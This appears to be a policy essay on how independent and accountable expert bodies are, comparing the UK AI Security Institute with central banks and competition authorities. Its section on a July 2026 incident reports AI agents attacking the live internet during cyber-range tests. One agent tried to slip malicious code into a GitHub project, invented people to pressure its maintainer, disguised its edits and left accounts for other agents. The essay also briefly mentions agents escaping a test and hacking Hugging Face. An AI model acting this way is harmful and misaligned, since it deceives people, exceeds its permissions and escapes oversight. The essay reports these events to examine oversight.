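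Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers to keep its access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the talks included a gathering the King hosted in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations. Gemini 4 Argon belongs to Google, but the request Politico described concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not list the other models. The government had never disclosed the extent of the dispute or confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so his announcement is hard to read as the end of it. When a journalist asked about future access, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

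The episode also tied AISI more closely to its own government, because ministers had to negotiate with the White House on its behalf. A minister who has just regained access to American models might prefer that AISI not embarrass an American company soon afterwards. No published evidence shows that this has happened, but a law protecting the director's job would not remove the temptation. A law requiring developers to submit their models would not guarantee access either, because the US government could still forbid them to comply. The European Union has more leverage because its law covers any company that offers a model in the EU, though a company under enough pressure could withdraw its model from that market.

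### Who held AISI to account in July 2026

In the last week of July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had AI agents try to solve two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, to compare the ranges. (An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own.) The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

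In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, where programmers share code. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

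The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI accepted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Faulty instructions had also led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the unrestricted access and the missing filters.

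AISI did best on information, the first of Bovens's three steps of accountability. It told GitHub, contacted other affected parties, and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. About a week after discovering the problem, it published a summary and a technical report that described its own mistakes. Only Eastern Eye reports that AISI also notified the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. This may be right, but the same article wrongly describes the 122 runs as 122 different AI systems.

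Narayan told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly". He was responsible for AISI, which gave him a reason to present the episode as a success. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to him about a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), contains four questions about that incident and none about AISI's own.

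Another committee struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, had waited almost two months for confirmation, and had then been offered a date when members would be away. The delay shows how little practical power a parliamentary committee had over an institute with no statutory duty to report to it. It does not show that AISI was avoiding questions about its test, because Byrne's committee was studying AI and the workforce.

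AISI largely judged itself. It promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of its tests and a search of past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, though the two had yet to agree on its scope. According to AISI's list of posts, on 1 October it published an update on its security changes, and on 23 October an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. These measures are sensible, and many public bodies would have disclosed less. But AISI chose the remedies and the reviewer itself, and no parliamentary committee, court or auditor required any of them.

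The government's plans may not add outside review of AISI's work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, in October Narayan proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill so that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", and he asked AISI to help develop ways of responding to them. AISI would then help design procedures that could later apply to its own tests. Ministers could already replace AISI's director after a failure, but they could also use that power after an accurate but unwelcome report.

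### How independent each institute is

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers over developers, but it is part of the European Commission and cannot resist it as a separate body could. Unlike Europe's data protection authorities, it has no legal guarantee of independence. The Commission decides whether to fine a company, and it also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. The Office's only protection comes from the EU treaties, which forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, though a French or German minister who wants leniency for a local developer can still lobby the Commission.

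CAISI lacks the AI Office's legal powers and AISI's funding. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would also find it difficult to protect CAISI's director from a president who disliked a test result. In the September dispute, a White House office reportedly made the request to the companies. If so, the decision about which other governments could examine American models was political, and CAISI did not control it.

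AISI has the expertise of an independent body but not the legal position. Its staff have no commercial stake in showing that a model is safe, and they have published findings that developers had reason to dislike. This gives it limited independence from industry, which may be what CEPA means when it calls London the best place for an "independent appraisal". But AISI is a well-funded part of the government and, unlike a central bank, has no formal independence from ministers, who can choose its subjects, director and department.

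## Whether freedom from political control improves results

A law protecting AISI's director would be worth little if protected bodies did no better work than bodies under a minister. Majone and Tucker also defend delegation by its results, so researchers can test their argument. Most of the evidence concerns central banks, because their charters set out their independence in detail and countries publish inflation rates. There is less evidence on regulators, and it relies on ratings of their work.

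### How researchers score a central bank

Most studies begin by scoring the central bank's charter on much the same points as Gilardi and Maggetti's checklist for regulators, and also on whether the bank has to lend the government money. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review for the US Congress, compares the main scales. Bade and Parkin scored 12 banks from 1 to 4. Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini counted 15 features of the law. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti gave 72 countries a legal score between 0 and 1 in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*.

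| Country | Bade and Parkin | Grilli and colleagues | Cukierman and colleagues | Average inflation, 1970s (%) | Average inflation, 1980s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 13 | 0.69 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 12 | 0.64 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| United States | 3 | 12 | 0.48 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Japan | 3 | 6 | 0.18 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6 | 0.27 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Italy | 1.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
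| Greece | not scored | 4 | 0.55 | 12.3 | 20.1 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 3 | 0.24 | 11.4 | 12.5 |

All three scales rate the central banks of Germany and Switzerland as the most independent, and both countries had low inflation. Ratings for some other countries differ much more. Greece's central bank is near the bottom of one scale but above the US Federal Reserve on another. Japan had the lowest inflation in the table in the 1980s, although two of the scales rate its central bank as having little independence.

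Part of the disagreement is about what independence means. Most scales give a bank a higher score if the law makes stable prices its main goal, because the governor can cite that goal when refusing a minister. Debelle and Fischer treated the same goal as a restriction, because it stops the bank from choosing another. Majone and Tucker wanted elected leaders to set the goal, so in their terms it belongs to the mandate, and a scale that counts it as independence partly measures how clear the mandate is.

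### The link with low inflation

The best-known result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which averaged two of the scales and compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. The policy note *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023) describes the correlation as nearly perfect. Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment, so countries appeared able to keep inflation low without harming either, as Barro and Gordon's model predicts.

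But Alesina and Summers only plotted the countries on diagrams, without allowing for other things that might explain the pattern. When Fuhrer (1997) used the same countries and the same index, independence accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in inflation, and the link disappeared once he allowed for other economic conditions. Campillo and Miron (1997) also allowed for other causes, including political instability and openness to trade, but still found a large effect in 18 high-income countries. Their data began in 1973, whereas Alesina and Summers also included earlier years. This may matter because until the early 1970s most rich countries had fixed exchange rates, which limited how far their inflation could differ, whatever their central bank laws.

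More awkwardly for defenders of independence, the Congressional Research Service notes that limits on lending to the government accounted for most of the effect on inflation in studies of rich countries. The rules that shield a central bank's board from politicians had a negligible effect. Grilli and colleagues found a reliable link between this kind of political independence and low inflation only in the 1970s. When Cukierman and colleagues split their legal score into its parts, only the limits on lending helped explain inflation in industrial countries.

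A limit on lending is still a form of freedom from political control, since a minister cannot order the bank to print money to pay the government's bills. But it is much narrower than the independence Majone had in mind, and it does not depend on who appoints the governor. The finding may also hold only in rich countries, because in developing countries every main component of the legal score is associated with lower inflation.

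Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, conducted a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 59 earlier studies. They found significant publication bias, which arises when journals prefer striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. After correcting for it, they still found that independence lowers inflation. They also concluded that the choice of scale did not explain why studies disagree, although the working-paper version had described the result for rich countries as sensitive to both the scale and the period. Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, pooled 282 estimates and found the same negative relation between independence and inflation in former communist countries and elsewhere.

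Pooling many studies makes a chance result less likely, but it cannot remove an error that most of them share. Nearly all of these studies compare countries that chose their own central bank laws, which could be a source of such an error.

### Countries that dislike inflation

Suppose the voters of a country remember a currency collapse and punish any government that lets prices rise. Their politicians will keep inflation low, and will also be willing to create an independent central bank, since they give up little by doing so. A researcher would find an independent bank and low inflation together, even if the bank had changed nothing.

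Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, complained that the discussion treated governments' choices of central bank law as random. He pointed to the financial industry as a source of independence. Because banks are lenders, they have a reason to use their political power to press for low inflation and a central bank that will deliver it. On this account, the law reflects who has influence, and a country that copied Germany's law without Germany's politics would not get the same results.

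Comparing the same country before and after a reform should help, because its voters and banks change slowly, but a wider trend can look like an effect of the reform. New Zealand restructured its central bank in 1990, and its average inflation fell from 12.5 per cent in the 1980s to 2.0 per cent in the 1990s. However, inflation fell almost everywhere in those years. The average for 18 industrial countries went from 8.1 to 3.2 per cent, and American inflation nearly halved without any comparable reform. New Zealand's inflation fell by more than most, but it also started higher.

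The timing of reforms also makes their effect hard to judge. Across 154 countries between 1972 and 2017, reforms of central bank law tended to follow periods of high inflation. Inflation is likely to fall after an unusually bad period even without a reform, so people can mistakenly credit the new law for the improvement.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that making central banks independent reduced inflation in countries with a middling level of constraint on politicians, and had little or no effect elsewhere. A law protecting the governor seems to need some support from other institutions, because an unrestrained ruler can ignore the law or frighten the governor. It seems to add little where parliament and the courts already restrain the ruler well, perhaps because policy was sound before the reform.

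### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

The theory is about how politicians actually treat a central bank, which can differ from what its charter allows. Cukierman and colleagues tried to measure this treatment by counting how often governors lost their jobs and by sending questionnaires to specialists in 23 countries. Turnover reveals little in rich countries, because few governors there leave early.

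*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) measures political pressure more directly, by counting presidents' contacts with Federal Reserve officials. American presidents' daily schedules, which record whom they met and telephoned, show more than 800 such contacts from 1933 to 2016, lasting 53 minutes on average. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. The Fed's legal protection was much the same under both presidents, so a scale based on its charter would miss the difference.

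A meeting is not necessarily pressure, since a president may simply want advice in a recession. Drechsel dealt with this in several steps:

1. He combined the number of contacts in each quarter with figures for output, prices and interest rates, and used a statistical model to remove whatever past economic conditions would have predicted.
2. He defined a burst of political pressure as one in which contacts rise, interest rates fall and prices go up.
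3. He assumed that such a burst was the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971, when Nixon was preparing for re-election and saw Arthur Burns, the bank's chairman, 17 times in a single quarter.
4. He then traced what usually followed a burst of this kind.

The historical evidence for the third step is good. Burns wrote in his private diary that Nixon would "do anything to be reelected", and recorded a stern letter from him demanding a larger money supply. In the last quarter of 1971 monetary policy was more than 1.5 percentage points looser than the economy seemed to warrant. Nixon got this looser policy without dismissing anyone. On the bank's policy committee, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes before the election favoured tighter policy than Burns obtained, while 12 of the 17 after it favoured looser policy.

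Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure on the Fed as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade, or roughly an extra 0.7 per cent a year. Output does not rise and unemployment does not fall, so the president does not get the boom he wanted. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the price rise at more than 8 per cent.

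This evidence avoids the main problem with comparing countries, because Americans' tolerance of inflation did not suddenly rise in the autumn of 1971. But the definition of pressure already includes some rise in prices, so the direction of the first movement is an assumption. The findings are how large the rise is, how long it lasts, and that output does not gain. The main episode also coincided with the end of the dollar's link to gold. To test whether this explained the results, Drechsel left out the data on contacts and modelled a general inflation shock in 1971, which raised prices only briefly. His main results were similar when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the bank in the 1960s. Some historians still doubt that Burns gave in. Robert Hetzel accepts that Nixon pressed him, but argues that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as the power of trade unions. If so, Burns might have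 kept policy loose even without the pressure.

Drechsel's study is the best support for the first view, although it covers only one central bank and relies heavily on one president. It also suggests that the law is only part of what protects a central banker from political pressure.

### Competition authorities in 30 countries

No single figure measures a regulator's performance the way the inflation rate measures a central bank's. A competition authority may bring many cases because it is vigilant or because it has failed to deter violations. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty therefore used ratings from the *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that each year gives authorities one to five stars for how well they work. The ratings combine a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers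 and economists, with the judgement of the publication's staff.

The study covers 30 rich countries from 2005 to 2014, with 315 yearly ratings. Koop and Hanretty scored each authority's formal independence on 18 points of law, such as how long its board members serve. They separately scored its formal accountability to politicians on 11 points, mainly its duties to send plans, budgets and reports to the government or parliament, and parliament's right to question its head. They controlled for staff size, the authority's powers and experience, and the overall quality of the country's administration.

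An authority that was average in all respects had a 20 per cent chance of earning four stars or more. Moving it into the top fifth for independence, with everything else unchanged, raised the chance to just over 40 per cent. The model predicted a smaller improvement from hiring 100 more staff. Moving the authority into the top fifth for accountability lowered the chance to 11.6 per cent, but this effect was less certain and was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Koop and Hanretty also could not confirm that independence works better when combined with accountability, which is what Majone's account would suggest.

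Independence and accountability were almost unrelated across the authorities (a correlation of −0.16, which could easily be due to chance), so legislators can evidently provide either without the other. The result for accountability is still a poor reason to abolish it. Annual plans and reports create paperwork, and most of the 11 points concern paperwork. Officials may also anticipate what the politicians who read their reports would like. The study did not cover duties to courts or the public. As Koop and Hanretty point out, accountability to elected politicians also serves democracy, which may be worth some loss of quality.

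Their result for independence also needs caution. They left out authorities inside ministries, so they compared more independent bodies with less independent ones and did not test whether independent bodies outperform government departments. Most authorities receive nearly the same rating every year, so the 315 ratings provide less information than 315 unrelated ratings would. Some authorities also do not fit the result. Germany's Federal Cartel Office, whose merger decisions a minister can set aside, has one of the lowest scores for formal independence, yet its rating rose from four stars to five. Mexico's authority had the highest independence score after 2013 but earned three stars.

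The ratings may also reward what competition lawyers admire. The publication looks for vigorous enforcement, victories in court and up-to-date economics. A body run by specialists serving long terms may well produce these, and a minister who told it to go easier on small firms would make it look worse, even if most voters agreed with him. Only about one in seven of the identified experts answered the survey. The World Economic Forum asked business executives how effective competition policy was, and their answers correlated only moderately with the star ratings (0.38). The executives have their own bias, since many would prefer a lenient regulator.

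Reverse causation is a risk here as well. Koop and Hanretty checked whether poor ratings led governments to impose more accountability and found no evidence of it. But independence and quality could still have a common cause, since a government that takes competition seriously may give its authority both legal independence and good staff.

### American federal programmes

Under President George W. Bush, the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave 1,016 federal programmes a score out of 100 for their purpose, planning, management and results. Independent commissions ran 75 of them, and ordinary departments ran most of the rest. The commissions' programmes averaged 74.4 points and the others 66.3. Commissions run few grant programmes, which tended to score badly whoever ran them, and allowing for the type of programme reduces the gap to 5.7 points, with a margin of error from 1.5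 to 9.8.

The Office answered to the president, so it had no obvious motive to flatter bodies he did not control. That makes the result more credible, but it does not show that independence was the cause. Among ordinary agencies, those whose leaders had more protection from the president scored no better than the rest. Freedom from political review of their decisions made no clear difference either. The commissions' advantage may instead come from having several leaders with different opinions, who are more likely to notice one another's mistakes. Congress may also have given the large departments its vaguest programmes, for which good results are harder to show.

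The gap was widest in research, where commissions averaged 90.4 points against 73.4 for other bodies. The National Science Foundation accounts for most of this gap, with ten of its 11 programmes receiving the top grade. Its success may be due to its independence, its board of scientists or something else, and a single case is not enough to tell which. Also, the Office judged how well officials ran the programmes, which is different from how good the research was.

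### What carries over to safety bodies

No comparable data seem to exist for safety regulators or AI evaluation institutes. Economists can judge a central bank every month, whereas a nuclear inspectorate may go decades without an accident whether it is managed well or badly. Governments have also given safety regulators less legal independence than other regulators, as Gilardi and Maggetti found for food and the environment. If governments keep the most control over the most contentious regulators, a simple comparison between sectors would confuse the effect of independence with the difficulty of the work.

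The reasons for expecting independence to help central banks apply only partly to AISI. The argument from credible commitment is weak in its case, because AISI does not set a policy that investors must trust for decades. The risk for a testing institute is that officials will soften a finding, delay it or choose an easier subject. Drechsel's work makes that risk plausible, since it suggests that private contact can change an expert body's decisions without any change in the law. The studies of central banks also suggest that a rule against one specific kind of interference may help more than general protection for the leadership. For a testing institute, that might be a rule that ministers cannot alter or withhold a test result, though nobody has tested whether the comparison with central banks holds.

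Most of these studies also do not measure independence from industry. Koop and Hanretty measured only independence from politicians, and warned that capture by industry is more likely when a body regulates a single sector. Protecting AISI from ministers would not reduce its dependence on developers, and could increase it if the institute lost a minister's help in obtaining models.

A convincing study would have to create differences in political control by experiment, because history does not provide them. Several institutes could agree to test the same models, into which an outside team had secretly built known weaknesses. A lottery would send each draft report either to a minister's office before publication or straight to the public. Judges who did not know which route a report had taken would count the weaknesses that the testers found and those that reached the published version, and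 rate how clearly it described them. Comparing each draft with its published version would show whether ministers' offices made reports worse. The study could also detect whether testers softened their drafts in advance, by comparing drafts across the two routes, provided that the testers knew the result of the lottery before they began to write.

Such an experiment would measure honest reporting, but not whether an independent institute chooses better subjects or recruits better staff over ten years. To find that out, researchers would need to follow institutes through changes in their legal status and record their contacts with ministers and the dangers they missed. Because so few institutes exist, the answer would come slowly and be uncertain.

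## How a body can be held to account by its results

A parliament that has set up an independent body needs to know whether that body is doing its job, as well as whether independence helps on average. Majone counted accountability by results as a main source of legitimacy for unelected institutions, and argued that it works only if the body has a strict commitment to specific goals. If an energy regulator's task is to keep power cuts below 40 minutes a year for the average household, everyone can see when it fails, whereas a regulator whose task is to serve the public interest can describe almost any year as a success.

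Accountability by results adds a standard fixed in advance to Bovens's information, debate and judgement. In full, it has six steps:

1. Elected leaders set a goal that is specific enough for the body to miss.
2. Someone outside the body measures the result.
3. The body reports on its progress at regular intervals.
4. If it misses the goal, it explains why.
5. An independent assessor examines the explanation.
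6. A consequence follows.

A body that measures its own results can hide a failure, and one that nobody assesses can rely on a poor excuse.

### The Bank of England's open letters

British law requires the Treasury to define price stability for the Bank of England at least once a year. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the existing target of 2 per cent inflation (ABC Money, *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target*, 2026). The target is symmetric, so inflation of 1 per cent is as much of a miss as inflation of 3 per cent. The Office for National Statistics calculates the inflation rate independently of the Bank.

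If inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, he must explain why inflation has moved, what the Bank is doing about it and how long inflation should take to return to target. He must also describe the Bank's trade-off between steady inflation and steady output. If inflation is still that far from the target after three months, he must write again.

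The governor, Andrew Bailey, had to write such a letter in spring 2026 because inflation had reached 3.3 per cent in March. Bailey (2026) attributed the latest rise mainly to the war in the Middle East, which had restricted oil and gas shipments. Petrol had risen from 130 pence a litre in February to about 157 pence in April. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, had nevertheless kept its rate at 3.75 per cent.

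The letter has enough detail for a reader to test this explanation. Inflation was already 3.0 per cent in February, a full point above target and just short of the level that requires a letter. Energy directly contributed only 0.3 points to the March figure, while the price of services had risen by 4.5 per cent in a year. The war therefore explains why inflation rose enough to require a letter, but not why it was already so close to that level. In the Bank's defence, its February forecast had shown inflation falling to about 2 per cent from April, and the war prevented that fall.

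Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, replied the same day in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledging the Bank's projections for the next two quarters. In the autumn the Bank twice raised its forecast for peak inflation. The September figures below come from Khaleej Times' *Bank of England shifts tone toward rate hikes* (2026), and the November figures from the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026).

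| Announcement in 2026 | Latest inflation figure | What the Bank expected | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 3.3% (March) | 3.3% in the third quarter, then somewhat higher | Held at 3.75% |
| 17 September | 3.1% (August) | Slightly over 4% in early 2027 | Held at 3.75%, by six votes to three |
| 5 November | 3.5% (September) | About 5% by the middle of 2027 | Raised to 4%, by eight votes to one |

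The revisions do not prove that the Bank had been careless, because energy prices had kept rising. But because the Bank publishes its forecasts and votes, critics could argue about its judgement without having to guess what it was. Catherine Mann, a critic who sat on the committee, said in October that the Bank had been slow to reassure markets, and in November she voted for a larger increase, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023*.

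The Bank's remit sets no penalty for missing the inflation target beyond having to write a letter explaining why. The governor sent the same kind of letter when inflation was 10.1 per cent (HM Treasury, 2022). By September 2026 inflation had been above target in all but three months of the previous five years, and Bailey was still governor. Ministers' replies have been mild. In December 2025, Reeves acknowledged Bailey's reasons and welcomed his judgement that price pressures were easing (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2025).

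One argument for this mildness is that a chancellor who could dismiss the governor whenever inflation was high could privately threaten to do so, and Nixon's treatment of Arthur Burns suggests that some politicians would. The British system relies instead on embarrassment and officials' concern for their reputations, much as Tucker recommended. It is hard to tell whether that is enough, because nobody knows how the Bank would have behaved under a harsher rule.

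### New Zealand's contract with its governor

New Zealand tried a harsher rule. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989*, which took effect in February 1990, made stable prices the purpose of monetary policy. The central bank's governor and the finance minister then signed a public contract that set a numerical target. Brash (1996), written while Don Brash was governor, gives the target as inflation between 0 and 2 per cent over each 12 months, with allowances for certain shocks. The bank chose how to reach the target, but the governor could lose his job for "inadequate performance", as Brash recalled in a speech published by the BIS, an international organisation of central banks.

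The bank's board monitored the governor but took no part in his decisions, according to *Inflation targeting three decades on*, an essay on Brash's website. The board could therefore assess the results without having to defend its own choices.

The contract was first seriously tested in the mid-1990s, when inflation approached the limit. The economist Brian Easton recounted in *Banking on Inflation* that a newspaper suggested Brash's future was in doubt, and that the finance minister said he would ask the board for a report. Inflation then rose slightly above 2 per cent, and in April 1996 the directors wrote that they regretted the breach, but that it should not "call into question the Governor's performance or his continued employment". The San Francisco Fed's *Accountability in Practice* quotes their letter and regards the bank's credibility as intact.

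Brash stayed, and the target became easier to meet. The next agreement allowed inflation of up to 3 per cent (New Zealand Gazette, 1997). A later version required inflation of 1 to 3 per cent only "on average over the medium term" (Scoop, *Is the Reserve Bank the cure or the disease?*). The board was lenient again in 2015, when a different governor, Graeme Wheeler, had missed his target after raising interest rates the year before. Outside observers thought he had raised them too fast and too far, but the board in effect found no mistake, according to Ruth (2015), in *Reserve Bank board gives governor Wheeler a free pass despite target miss*.

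These episodes have two plausible explanations. The threat of dismissal may have kept the governors careful enough that their misses were small and forgivable. Or dismissal may be so severe that nobody will impose it for a miss of a fraction of a point, which would mean the contract had no usable penalty. A scale of penalties would avoid this problem. For example, a governor might lose part of his pay for a small miss and risk his job only for a large and lasting one.

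Some still defend the threat of dismissal. Croaking Cassandra's *Dismissing top public officials* (2023), a post on a New Zealand economics blog, argues that anyone with great power must risk losing the job, because annual reports and occasional committee hearings are too weak a check. Dismissal for missing a published target also differs from the power that *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the American president, because a governor who meets the target is safe even if the minister dislikes him. But this protection is incomplete. Someone must still decide what counts as inadequate performance, and a hostile minister might be less forgiving than Brash's directors were.

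### How results can mislead

A body with several goals can excuse failure at one by pointing to another. The Bank of England's goals are ranked, as Tucker wanted, so it must support growth and employment only as far as price stability allows. But the ranking does not settle how fast inflation must return to target. In May 2026 Bailey said that a period of above-target inflation was appropriate because the economy was weak (The Independent, *Bank of England can tolerate inflation above 2% target, says Bailey*, 2026). That may have been the right choice, but his April letter promised a return to 2 per cent "in the medium term" without giving a date, so it is hard to say when the promise has failed. New Zealand's law also became less simple, as by 2021 Parliament had given monetary policy "economic objectives" in the plural.

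Luck is harder to deal with. A closed shipping route can push inflation above target even if the central bank chose the right interest rate, and falling oil prices can bring inflation back to target even if it chose the wrong one. New Zealand's early contracts made allowances for events such as natural disasters and changes in sales tax. Such allowances protect a governor from blame for bad luck, but a governor could also use them to excuse bad decisions.

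Another answer is to judge decisions by what officials knew at the time. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's own bulletin, Ford, Kendall and Richardson (2015) proposed asking whether the bank used all the relevant information and learned from its forecasting errors. An outsider can apply that standard more credibly than the bank's own staff. When the economist Lars Svensson reviewed New Zealand's monetary policy, the bank admitted to him that it had been wrong to rely on an index of monetary conditions, according to its *Reserve Bank Submission On Monetary Policy Review*. An inflation figure alone would not have revealed that mistake. Svensson's terms of reference did not require him to say whether the bank should pursue price stability alone, which is a choice for elected leaders.

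Officials may also improve the measure without improving what it is meant to measure. In 1996 New Zealand's target applied to "underlying" inflation, which the central bank calculated itself by leaving out certain price changes. Ordinary inflation had gone above 2 per cent before the underlying rate did. Nobody has shown that the bank manipulated the figure, but it had an obvious interest in the result. The 1997 agreement used the ordinary consumer price index instead.

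Taking the measure away from the body does not remove every temptation, because politicians also have an interest in it. In October 2026 one British index put inflation at 3.6 per cent and another put it at 4.2 per cent, using largely the same prices. According to HotNews.ro's *Inflația*, the British government saved money in 2010 by switching from one index to the other. A measure can also be wrong by accident. The published inflation figure for April 2025, 3.5 per cent, was 0.1 percentage points too high because of an error in vehicle tax data, as HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025) notes, though the correct figure would still have required a letter.

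These methods work only if somebody reads the reports. Schillemans and Busuioc (2015), in *Predicting Public Sector Accountability*, argued that officials are often willing to explain themselves to forums that take little interest, whereas much of the theory of accountability expects officials to hide from watchful overseers. They called the forums' lack of interest "forum drift". One reason for it is that a member of parliament wins few votes by studying a regulator's annual report, especially in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

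The open letter is a partial remedy because the duty to explain begins at a published threshold, whether or not a politician has noticed the problem. AISI has no such threshold, so no rule required it to explain the July 2026 incident to Parliament.

### When success looks like nothing happening

Inflation is measured every month, but a body set up to prevent disasters may have nothing to count for decades. A quiet period is much weaker evidence of good work than it seems.

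Suppose a safety inspectorate is either good or poor, and nobody knows which. The chance of a disaster in any year is 1 per cent if it is good and 5 per cent if it is poor. Ten years then pass without a disaster. The probability of this is about 0.90 (0.99¹⁰) with a good inspectorate and about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰) with a poor one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the odds that the inspectorate is good at only 1.5 to 1.

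After *n* quiet years, the odds are (0.99 ÷ 0.95)ⁿ to 1. It takes about 73 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1, which would make most people fairly confident.

| Years without a disaster | Probability if the inspectorate is good | Probability if it is poor | Odds that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 7.9 to 1 |
| 73 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 20 to 1 |

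A good inspectorate has slightly less than an even chance of going 73 years without a disaster. A disaster is five times as likely under a poor inspectorate, so one disaster cancels the evidence of about 39 quiet years. A parliament that waits for results may therefore dismiss competent but unlucky officials and reward lucky but incompetent ones. The wait is longer for rarer disasters. If the yearly chances are 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 750 years.

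Some industries can shorten the wait by pooling their experience. If 15 similar reactors each have the same yearly risk, they provide 73 reactor-years of evidence in about five years. Pooling does not work well for advanced AI, because only a few companies make the most capable models, and they replace them so often that a safe year with one model is weak evidence about the next. An AI evaluation institute also cannot claim credit for a quiet year on that basis alone, since the cause may be a developer's safeguards, good policing or a lack of people who wanted to do harm.

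### Evidence that does not wait for a disaster

The quickest way to test whether an inspector can find what matters is to plant faults. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' record had looked good because the country had not suffered another attack like those of September 2001. The government immediately reassigned the acting head of the screening agency.

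An outside team could test an AI evaluation institute by training hidden weaknesses into a model and asking the institute's testers to find them. If the testers found 16 out of 20, their estimated success rate would be 80 per cent, although with so few weaknesses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. The result would also apply only to weaknesses like the planted ones, and real models may have dangerous weaknesses that nobody thought to plant.

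When nobody knows the right answer, repeat tests by others can still show how much the original testers miss. Suppose an institute finds 40 weaknesses in a model, a second team working separately finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The institute has found two-thirds of what the second team found. If it also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, the model has around 60. Biologists estimate the size of fish populations in much the same way. The estimate of 60 will be too low if both teams use similar methods, because they will find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones.

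An institute's forecasts can also be scored. Before each release, it might publish the probability that outsiders will break the model's safeguards within 90 days. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the safeguards break and 0 if they hold. A forecast of 80 per cent therefore scores 0.04 if they break and 0.64 if they hold, and lower is better. Anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent, and if safeguards nearly always break, anyone can do well by always predicting a break. The institute would have to beat such simple rules over many releases. The method is of little use for forecasting disasters, because after a year without one, forecasts of 1 and 5 per cent get almost the same score.

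Aviation safety relies heavily on reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. Such reports show where a system is weak before anyone dies. But they are a poor basis for ranking organisations, because a rising number may mean more danger or more honest reporting. If a minister punished an institute for reporting more near misses, the institute would probably report fewer.

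The most direct check is to compare what an institute found before a model's release with what happened afterwards. The institute could list the serious weaknesses that outsiders discovered in the first year and say how many it had already identified. But if testers report that a model can help someone make a weapon and the developer repairs it, the warning may look like a false alarm because no harm followed. The comparison should therefore count a confirmed and repaired weakness as a success, which requires someone to check that the weakness was real.

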